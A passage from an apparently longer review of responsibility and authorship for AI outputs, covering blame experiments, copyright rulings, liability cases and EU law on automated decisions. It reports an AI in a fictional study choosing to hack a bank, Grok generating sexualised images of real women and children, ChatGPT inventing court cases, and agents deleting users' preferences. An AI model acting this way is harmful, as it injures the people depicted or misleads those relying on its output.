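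People blamed a human more than an AI in the same position. They gave Brown 94 points of blame for choosing to hack the bank and the AI 74. For making the vague request, they gave Brown 50 and the AI 26. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to refuse an instruction, so a human who follows one seems to share the intention behind it.

Other experiments have not found this difference. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that agent was a human or a machine. Both sets of experiments found that breaking a norm attracts blame, but their results differ on whether people blame a machine less than a human for the same violation.

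Real cases also involve a company behind the AI. Carro and Lagnado repeated the goal-only story with new participants, adding a developer who had failed to test the system properly. The developer got the most blame (82), followed by the AI (68) and Brown (36). Brown's score had been 50 when the story didn't mention a developer, while the AI's score hardly changed.

Brown's score fell even though the new story made his conduct look worse, but the drop was only just statistically significant. In the new story, he had gone grocery shopping while the AI was running, although the developer expected users to watch it. When Brown ordered the hacking himself, adding a developer who had ignored warning signs made little difference to his blame.

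A survey about the hospital could be misleading for the same reason. If it asked only about the duty doctor and the ranking system, people might give the doctor blame they would otherwise have given to the company or the medical director.

### A nurse in, on or out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments that used a story much like the hospital's. An AI system that sorts incoming patients by urgency wrongly gives one a low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

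In the first experiment, 260 people read about a nurse who was in, on or out of the loop in the usual sense. They held the nurse about equally responsible in the first two cases, but their responsibility scores for a nurse out of the loop were lower by more than 1.39 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score for a nurse in the loop was higher than about 92% of the scores for a nurse out of the loop. Scores for the IT staff and the board changed less, and the AI's stayed much the same.

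These participants seemed to attach little importance to the difference between being in the loop and being on the loop, which is the basis of Baum and Laux's scheme. Their view was closer to that of Douer and Meyer, whose measure can give both roles the same score.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the set-up met the tracking and tracing conditions, which require that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that somebody understand it. When the set-up did not meet these conditions, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but the nurse's score did not change significantly. The abstract calls the shift pronounced, but the reported figures show that the conditions accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores for the IT staff and 3% for the board, after excluding the variation due to the loop.

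This is evidence that people don't share the tracing argument's view of who is out of the loop. They excused the nurse when she had no part in the decision, but not when nobody properly understood the system. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment varied the two conditions together and either could have caused the shift. The tracing condition also concerns whether someone understands the system in general, not whether the nurse could work out why it gave this patient a low priority.

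### Explanations and choices

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether explaining a particular output changes blame. They had 410 people decide from photographs which mushrooms were safe to eat, with advice from an AI app. About half also saw which parts of each photograph had influenced the AI and which example pictures it treated as similar. Everyone then imagined following the app's advice and making a friend ill by giving them a poisonous mushroom.

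People who had seen explanations blamed the AI slightly less (3.72 out of 7, compared with 4.15), but they did not blame themselves significantly more. A second study, with 501 people and three kinds of explanation, found no significant effect on either kind of blame. People did blame themselves more if they thought they could have recognised the mistake. This suggests that self-blame depends on whether people could have caught the error, which an explanation may or may not help them do.

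Most of these participants judged events they had only read about. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) instead had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone and choose what it should do each time it got into trouble. They had seven seconds for each choice. The screen showed six possible actions, but for some people an AI had blocked all but four, two or one of them. In the last of the ten rounds, the drone crashed whatever they did.

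People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from each other. People with one action could still reject it, but people in every group rarely rejected all their options, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

A doctor who can only sign the ranking or refuse it is in a similar position. In Baum and Laux's terms she is in the loop, but she might not feel that she has decided anything. Letting her choose between two rankings might change how she feels, even if she understood neither. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering people choices that make no real difference.

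### Sharing a mistake with an AI or a colleague

People with a restrictive AI felt less responsible, but in other experiments, people took more responsibility when they worked with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people, using stories about a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit finds that the pair has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nobody knows which of them caused it. Participants imagined themselves as the employee or judged somebody else in that role, then used sliders to divide the responsibility. Higher scores meant more responsibility for the employee.

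| Employee and mistake | Score with an AI | Score with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Participant, discrimination (first study) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Participant, discrimination (fourth study) | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Participant, loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Somebody else, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Somebody else, wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |

People consistently gave the employee more responsibility when the other team member was an AI, even when judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less autonomous than a human colleague. In their second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average gap of 12.2. That is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit the division they had already made.

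These results seem to conflict with the goal-only hacking story, in which people blamed the AI more than its user. Part of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee working with an AI to one working with a colleague, whereas Carro and Lagnado compared the user with the AI. In the first loan study, people paired with an AI still gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility.

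The stories also differ in whether they include the cause. In the hacking story, the AI chose the crime, so people had a reason to blame it. The loan stories don't include a cause, and people seem to have assumed by default that a human had more freedom to act. The drone experiment fits this explanation, because the people who felt less responsible were those whose AI had left them almost no freedom.

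The sliders may have contributed to the effect too. In the hacking study, people scored the AI and the user independently. In the loan studies, any responsibility taken from the AI had to go to the employee, so people who thought that software cannot be responsible, and that the bank or the developer was, could not say so. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not register their plans in advance, which would have made it harder to choose their analysis after seeing the results. Repeating the loan study with separate scores for the employee, the AI, the developer and the bank would show how much of the effect comes from the sliders.

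### Credit and blame for a blog post

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued in 2023 that using generative AI reduces the credit a person deserves for a good result but not the blame for a bad one. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public agrees by surveying 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore.

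In the story, Robin produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin writes it without AI, uses a standard language model, or uses a personalised one further trained on Robin's earlier writing. Participants scored Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table shows how using AI changed the average score. Brackets mark differences that were not statistically significant. The table leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the stories without AI.

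| Change compared with using no AI | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, standard model | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 |
| Credit, personalised model | (−4.2) | (−7.2) | (−6.7) |
| Blame, standard model | +11.4 | (+5.5) | (−3.1) |
| Blame, personalised model | +13.2 | (+2.7) | (+2.2) |

Using a standard model reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries and did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them. British participants even blamed Robin more for using AI. This is good evidence that many people's judgments follow the predicted pattern, at least when the user has been careless. Robin only skims the post in every version, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge someone who checked each claim and missed a subtle error.

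People in the UK, the US and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit for using a personalised model than for using a standard one. Personalisation doesn't make the post in the story any easier to trace to Robin's request, but it does mean that the model has learned from Robin's own work. Some participants mentioned this when they explained their scores, so they were tracing the post to Robin's past effort.

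Blame was simpler for one American participant, who wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

### Longer prompts and authorship

In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) had 31 people produce stories of 150 to 200 words. Each person tried all four of the study's methods, which involved either writing the story themselves or prompting GPT-3.5. Each time, they answered questions about how much the story felt like theirs, including how responsible they felt for it.

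| How people produced the story | Average ownership score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| Wrote it themselves | 6.29 |

This experiment compares coarse and detailed input without the crime that complicates the hacking study. People felt more ownership of a story when their prompt was longer and when the story resembled the prompt more closely. That supports the idea that a person's connection to an output depends on how much of it matches what they wrote. But longer prompts also took more thought, so the experiment can't separate the effect of resemblance from that of effort. Even when people's prompts were as long as the stories, they felt much less ownership than when they wrote every word themselves.

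More control affects people differently. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) describes a small study of tools that let people adjust an AI's assumptions before it generates anything. Half of the participants reported a strong sense of ownership over the results. Some of those who felt little ownership had started without a clear idea of what they wanted, and others felt that the AI's multiple-choice questions had steered them.

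People can also feel no ownership of a text without thinking that somebody else is its author. Joshi and Vogel describe an earlier experiment in which people chose or edited postcards written by an AI. The participants did not feel that the text was theirs, but they did not list the AI as an author either.

In *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025) asked 602 people about someone who writes a short novel with a low, medium or high degree of help from either a human or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants considered the writer to be the novel's author and responsible for it, but whether the helper was a human or an AI did not. However, participants gave human helpers more authorship and responsibility than AI helpers that had done the same work. Replacing a human ghostwriter with an AI would therefore reduce the helper's authorship and responsibility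 without changing the writer's, so some of the authorship seems to go to nobody.

With pictures, people may assign that missing share to others. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles, 2024) describes a competition for AI-generated art with 432 participants, some of whom made pictures while others judged them. Participants were most likely to name as authors the users and the artists whose work had helped to train the model, and less likely to name the AI or the company that developed it. On this view, artists who painted the clock towers in the training pictures might have some claim to the clock tower on the teacher's poster.

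People who made pictures gave themselves lower authorship ratings than the judges gave them, even though they overrated their own work when prize money was at stake. Lima and colleagues suggest that the picture-makers may have realised that authorship can bring liability as well as benefits. If so, people may answer "Did you make this?" differently depending on whether they expect a prize or a complaint.

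### What fictional cases can show

A fictional case lets researchers change one fact and keep the others the same, which is almost impossible with real accidents. If participants blame a nurse less when she is out of the loop, the researchers know that her fatigue and experience were the same in both versions of the story. But participants have nothing at stake, so their judgments of a fictional person may not predict whom they would sue, dismiss or forgive in real life.

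The experiments also give participants facts that people often dispute in real cases. Carro and Lagnado's participants read that investigators had confirmed what the AI did and why. Keeper had logs and a timeline but still could not agree with Anthropic on why agents had deleted its members' preferences. Someone judging such a case may spend most of their effort working out what happened, which these experiments leave out.

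The samples also do not represent everyone. Chinese participants did not give Robin significantly more credit for using a personalised model, but participants in the other three countries did. Opinions might change as people get used to AI, although UQ Schools Net's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that attitudes to the authorship of computer-generated text changed very little between surveys in 2017/2018 and 2024/2025.

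Knowing what the public thinks is still useful. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that people may see rules about responsibility as arbitrary or unfair if the rules clash with their intuitions, and may then be less willing to follow them. If a hospital told the dead patient's family that nobody was responsible because nobody could trace the ranking, it might be following its policy but still lose their trust. Lima and colleagues make the related point that copyright can encourage people to create things only if they understand what it protects.

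Popular judgments also matter in court. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and in some countries ordinary people sit on juries. Their findings could help a lawyer anticipate that jurors will look for a developer to blame, or judge a human who followed an AI's instruction more harshly than an AI that followed a human's. But jurors also hear evidence from both sides, receive instructions on the law and discuss the case with one another, and any of these might change their minds.

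Carro and Lagnado say their results count against a responsibility gap, because people still held humans causally responsible even when an AI had chosen the means. The results do count against a gap in people's willingness to hold someone responsible, but Matthias's argument is about whether anyone deserves the blame, and people can be quick to blame someone who doesn't. The nurse's score stayed about the same whether or not the system met the conditions for meaningful human control. This may mean that participants saw a good reason to hold her responsible, or that they blamed the person nearest to the patient, which Porter and colleagues warn against.

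Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments makes it especially hard to treat such scores as a measure of what people deserve. They retold the goal-only hacking story but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the crime and a tool that carried it out. Brown typed the same request and knew no more about what would follow, but his average blame score fell from 50 to 28.

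## Rulings and disputes over generated images and texts

Courts and government offices use one test to decide who owns an AI-generated picture or text, and quite different tests to decide who must answer for any harm it causes. They are supposed to be more consistent than the people who judged Brown, because they have to state a test, give reasons and apply the same test to the next person.

### Why a prompt does not make an author

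Copyright protects a work's expression, meaning its particular words, lines and colours, but not its ideas. Anyone may paint a school fair with a bouncy castle, but may not normally copy another painter's picture of one. In the United States, the Copyright Office decides which works to register, and owners usually need its decision before they can sue for infringement.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) applies this distinction to AI and concludes that, with the technology then generally available, a prompt alone gives users too little control over a picture's expression to make them its authors.

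The U.S. Copyright Office reasons from older cases about people who had others do the work. Someone who dictates a letter is its author because the typist adds nothing, but someone who gives a painter detailed directions usually isn't the author of the painting, because the painter decides how to carry them out. The Office thinks a prompter is like the painter's client but has even less control, since a client can oversee the painter and understand what the painter contributes.

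To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for an image of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, with a long list of instructions about light and focus. The image included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" the prompt asked for. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini filled those in, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, Gemini produced a very different cat.

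This is a problem for anyone who argues that a person is the author of an image because they can trace it to what they typed. The teacher can trace the castle on her poster to the words "bouncy castle", but on the Office's view those words express only an idea. The castle's colours and the shape of its turrets are expression, and she can't trace them to anything she typed.

Some commenters on the Copyright Office's plans argued that users gain control by revising their prompts, sometimes hundreds of times. The Office compares this to rolling dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. The effort spent on revising does not help, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work alone does not earn copyright.

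Others argued that users become authors when they adopt a picture as their own. The law professor Daniel Gervais replied that a gallery customer might find exactly the elephant at sunset she had imagined, but she would not have painted it.

Artists also benefit from accidents. Jackson Pollock did not decide where every drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera does not decide when an animal walks past. The Office answers that Pollock chose the colours, the layers and his own movements, while the photographer chose the angle, the place and the exposure. It considers how much they controlled, not how well they could predict the result.

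The answer is convincing for a one-line prompt, but less convincing when someone uses a planning tool to fix the position of every object. The Office accepts that better tools could change its conclusion, and adds that automatic prompt rewriting could strengthen it.

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, goes further and argues that generative AI breaks the causal chain between a person's intention and the finished work. He relies heavily on randomness. Unlike a word processor, which produces exactly what its user types, an image generator may return something different each time. But randomness can't be the whole explanation, because if the teacher's generator always used the same seed and drew the same clock tower, she would still not have chosen it. She is also causally responsible for the poster, so the chain isn't literally broken. The Office's narrower claim,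 that she controls too little of the expression, is easier to defend.

### What the user can own

A person who uses AI can still own part of the result. One artist drew a mask with roses and leaves by hand, then had a program turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The US Copyright Office registered the parts of her drawing still visible in the output, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems, but not the realistic lips or the lighting. It refused to register another applicant's image, which combined his own photograph with the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, partly because the result did not clearly show the photograph.

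Selection and arrangement can also count as human authorship. The Office accepted a comic book's text and layout but not its individual Midjourney pictures. Choosing one picture from several is not enough, and arranging only two or three elements generally isn't either. Editing may be enough if it adds something original, for example when someone uses a tool to select regions of a picture one after another and decide what goes in each. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* reports that the creator of one image program obtained a registration in 2025 for a picture with enough human authorship.

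Under these rules, the teacher has no copyright in her poster. If she cut out the castle, painted children around it and lettered the date by hand, she would have copyright in her painting and lettering, and perhaps in the arrangement, but another school could still copy the castle.

The Office is therefore using a more demanding kind of input-output tracing than the one in the tracing argument. It looks for something the person made that is still visible in the output, not just something that matches what they asked for.

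### Two American lawsuits

Jason Allen, whose Midjourney picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, is challenging the US Copyright Office in court. He applied to register the picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, in September 2022 without mentioning AI, but the Office knew from the publicity that he had used it. Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He eventually chose one, asked for variations on it, chose one of those, and then retouched and enlarged it with other software.

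An examiner offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed what Midjourney had made. He declined, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) issued its final refusal a year after he applied. Allen then sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter. According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), his lawyers argue that nobody could call a prize-winning picture "garden variety". The Office replies that it never called the picture that, and that it objects because Midjourney made most of it.

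The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th. That may be true, but the earlier prompts surely affected Allen. He saw each result and changed his next request, as a driver corrects the steering, so he was part of a control loop in the original engineering sense.

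The loop gave Allen control only if the pictures moved reliably towards what he wanted. The users in Vafa and colleagues' experiment improved little over five attempts, though Allen made far more. Nobody can check how closely his picture followed his prompts, because he refused to disclose them, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

Allen also relies on a 1951 ruling about engravings, in which the court suggested that an engraver whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental result as his own. The government answers that the engraver adopts his own slip, while Allen wants to adopt what a program produced. Allen concedes in his motion that picking up a shell on a beach may not make it one's own.

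The case was still pending on 25 November 2026, when Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*, reported that both sides had asked the judge to decide it without a trial. The decision could be narrow, because the government argues that the judge should ask only whether the refusal was reasonable on the evidence the Office had. The government also says in its brief that the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. A victory for the Office might therefore have little bearing on the tools people use now.

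In 2018, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner. The Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case that is now over.

An appeal court agreed in 2025, holding that American copyright law requires a human author. It pointed out that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, neither of which can apply to a machine. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. That leaves the appeal court's ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

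This decision was narrow, though some headlines made it sound like a ruling on all AI art. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* explains that Thaler presented the picture as the machine's own work, so the courts never had to decide how much human input is enough for copyright. Allen says he is the author and the machine was his tool, so his case is the better test for someone like the teacher.

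### Chinese courts ask for records

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a user who had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The defendant had removed the watermark that identified the user and used the picture without permission. According to the American report, the court relied on the user's selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments. The court held that these choices reflected his own intellectual effort and personal expression. Wolters Kluwer's *Beijing Internet Court Grants Copyright to AI-Generated Image for the First Time* adds that the court rejected the model's designers as possible authors because they had created only the tool. The court also said that users should disclose their use of AI.

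The contrast with Allen, who failed to register a picture after at least 624 rounds of prompting, is understandable because the Beijing court gave weight to the choices that went into the prompts and settings, while the American office considers whether such choices determined the details of the result.

Later Chinese decisions have been stricter. Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright"… First Ruling in China* reports that a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, denied copyright to pictures made only by entering prompts. In November 2025 a Shanghai court held that short, list-like prompts were not themselves protected by copyright. According to Wininger's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026), the judges also worried that protecting such prompts would restrict ordinary language.

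The Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat pendant, in a case it announced in September 2025. The National Law Review reports that the plaintiff, a content creator named Zhou, had no records from when he made the picture and instead offered a reconstruction made with the same software during the lawsuit. The court held that this could not show what he had originally done, and an appeal court agreed. One of the judges advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, selections and edits.

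This requirement nearly makes traceability a condition of ownership, although creators have to trace their own work, not the generator's calculations. It is sensible because nobody can tell from a finished work who did what, which is also why Amin and colleagues wanted evidence of how a text came about.

In *Intellectual Property 2026*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey Chinese decisions and say that a claim is also weaker if the plaintiff can't reproduce the output from the same prompts. This demand is harder to justify, because Conde and colleagues found that even the same prompt and seed can give different pictures. An honest creator with perfect records could therefore fail the test.

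Users who supply more than prompts still have a good chance of getting copyright protection. Mondaq reports that a criminal court in Guangzhou convicted two people of recording and reselling more than 1,700 short dramas made with AI. The defendants argued that copyright didn't protect the dramas because AI had generated them automatically, but the court found enough originality in the scripts, plot outlines and prompts that people had written.

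China has not settled whether AI-generated content can have copyright. Its Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes on 7 September 2026, but MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that they leave this question open. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the guidelines help judges apply existing law and create no new law. The Beijing Internet Court will have less influence on the answer because internet courts lost their jurisdiction over AI copyright cases in November 2025.

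Japan's official guidance on copyright in generated works treats the number of attempts and the user's selection from several outputs as relevant factors, while the U.S. Copyright Office gives neither much weight. A British law from 1988 protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. If courts apply that law to image generators, a British teacher might own the copyright in a generated clock tower that she neither wanted nor controlled.

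### Sexualised pictures made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women by asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok often generated the pictures and posted them publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days.

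Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This resembles the tracing argument, because the bikini in the picture can be traced directly to the user's request. The claim is reasonable as applied to users, since someone who asks for a sexualised picture of a stranger and gets one can hardly attribute the result to the random seed.

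The users' responsibility does not rule out the company's. X first restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. If the company could refuse such requests in January, it could presumably have refused them in December. It decided which kinds of request Grok would carry out, even though it did not know what each user would type.

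The first official responses mostly targeted the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom began investigating whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content. That week, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop the practice. Later that month, the European Commission opened proceedings over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. In February French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices as part of a criminal investigation that partly concerned the pictures. A woman whose photographs users had altered also sued xAI in New York.

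None of these steps was a finding that the company had broken the law, but they show that regulators did not think a user's prompt settled who was responsible. Courts have sometimes taken the same view in copyright cases. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that in February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that an AI platform had infringed copyright when it generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, even though users had requested them by typing his name.

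### Too little control to own, enough to be liable

By the US Copyright Office's reasoning, a user who types "put her in a bikini" is not the author of what Grok adds to the photograph, because the user does not choose the lighting, the fabric or the shape of the shadows. But the woman in the photograph objects that someone made a sexualised picture of her without her consent, and the user asked for that picture, regardless of who chose the details.

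Copyright does not protect the idea behind a picture, but in a case like this most of the harm comes from the idea. A short prompt can therefore give someone too little control over a picture to own it, but enough to be liable for it. China's 2026 guidelines leave open whether a user can own AI-generated content. CADE Project's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines* explains that they do forbid individuals to make or distribute recognisable digital replicas of other people without consent.

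A person can be held responsible for publishing an AI-generated image even if they didn't write the prompt. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, makes it a crime in many circumstances to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including one made with AI.

This is a legal counterpart to the credit–blame asymmetry that Porsdam Mann and colleagues described, but the two have different grounds. Their argument was mainly about carelessness, while many of Grok's users acted deliberately. People can also be legally liable without being to blame. If the clock tower on the teacher's poster turned out to be a copy of a photographer's work, she would not deserve blame, since she did not choose that detail and could not trace it. But she could be liable under American law for printing it, even though she does not own it. Her innocence might reduce what she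 had to pay, but it would not be a complete defence.

### Signing what a machine wrote

Lawyers who sign court papers written with AI can be fined for false statements in them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without checking it. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also faulted the two lawyers for standing by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

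In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, three lawyers signed a document that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who had used AI to draft it $3,000 and removed him from the case. The other two were fined $1,000 each, although they had neither used the AI nor read the document. In the same year, the High Court in England referred a solicitor to his regulator because 18 of the 45 citations in his filings were to cases that did not exist. He had relied on his client's research. The court warned that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings.

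In these decisions, the courts punished lawyers for failing to check their citations, regardless of how the language model came to invent the cases. The lawyers could not have traced how it did so, and they didn't need to, because looking up a citation takes a few minutes. Under the American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

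A lawyer and the duty doctor both sign documents that a machine produced, but the same rule would be much harder for the doctor to follow. A lawyer can establish with near certainty whether a cited case exists, whereas the doctor has no database that shows whether the man should have been 41st, so she would need time on the wards to check.

Checking is also harder when an AI writes a mathematical proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 because its programme committee thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public, with the authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared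 with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

The rules don't require authors to find the result themselves, and the video doesn't prove that they did. An author might learn the proof from the AI that wrote it and still explain it well. That explanation would be a poor reason to praise the author's ingenuity but a fair reason to hold the author responsible for the paper's claims, because someone who understands a proof can answer questions about it and see what has to change if a step is wrong.

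## Rulings and incidents involving automated decisions

Someone who is refused a loan because of a credit score usually has nothing they can check. European law gives that person rights against the organisations behind the score, and most of these rights do not depend on anyone being able to follow the calculation.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete the parts she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the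 decisions.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's top court, the CJEU (2023), held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies strongly on the score. The German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated the score in this case, had argued that it made no decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refused a loan if the score was too low.

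The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculated it. Each could refer OQ to the other, and OQ might never get an explanation.

As a result, this kind of scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

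A bank employee who signs every refusal is in the loop in the usual sense, but under this ruling her signature may not be enough to make the decision a human one. The judges looked at how far the score determined the outcome. Douer and Meyer's measure is similar in that a person who always follows the machine scores zero.

The hospital's duty doctor could be in the same position. If she changed the order on only two mornings a year, the hospital would struggle to show that she, not the system, decided whom the nurses saw first. The comparison is not exact, because the ruling was about loans and an outside agency. A court would also first have to accept that a place in a queue affects patients significantly, as it plainly did for the man ranked 41st. The GDPR is stricter about health data, which organisations may use for such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves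 a substantial public interest.

### What counts as an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", or even to explain properly why it could not. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the CJEU what the firm should do.

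According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, nor, according to the judgment itself, is a detailed description of every step. If the firm thinks the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

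Process traceability is neither sufficient nor necessary to meet this standard. A customer could follow every step of a 3,000-line scorecard and still not know what to dispute. And by running the system again with one value changed, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, a firm can often say "you would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two years" without anyone understanding the steps inside the system.

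The words "actually applied" set a stricter requirement, because a plausible explanation isn't enough if it doesn't match what the system did. A firm therefore takes a legal risk if it uses a neural network too large for anyone to explain. The customer doesn't have to show that an explanation was possible.

### Logs, overseers and postponed deadlines

The GDPR mainly gives rights to the person at the receiving end. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on the companies that supply AI systems and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include listed uses, such as credit scoring, recruitment and emergency triage, and AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Three of the rules concern tracing and oversight:

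- Logs: the system must automatically record events while it runs. Suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Human oversight: suppliers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Deployers must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Explanation: someone whom a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the listed uses.

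Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone the duties on logs and oversight until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only systems classified as high-risk, so it is unlikely to help many people before those dates.

The man's family could eventually ask for an explanation under the Act if the hospital's ranking counts as emergency triage. If the ranking is high-risk only because it is a medical device, they would have to rely on the GDPR or national law instead.

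None of these duties requires the hospital to work out why the man came 41st. A log might record only that the system produced the list at 7.02 and the doctor approved it at 7.03. That would not explain his rank, but it would be strong evidence that nobody had checked 200 patients.

### Adding a person without asking why

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (*Humans in the Loop*, 2023) argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without working out what that person can achieve. They define a human in the loop as someone involved in one particular algorithmic decision. They say that more than forty government policies in the United States require human involvement in algorithms or oversight of them.

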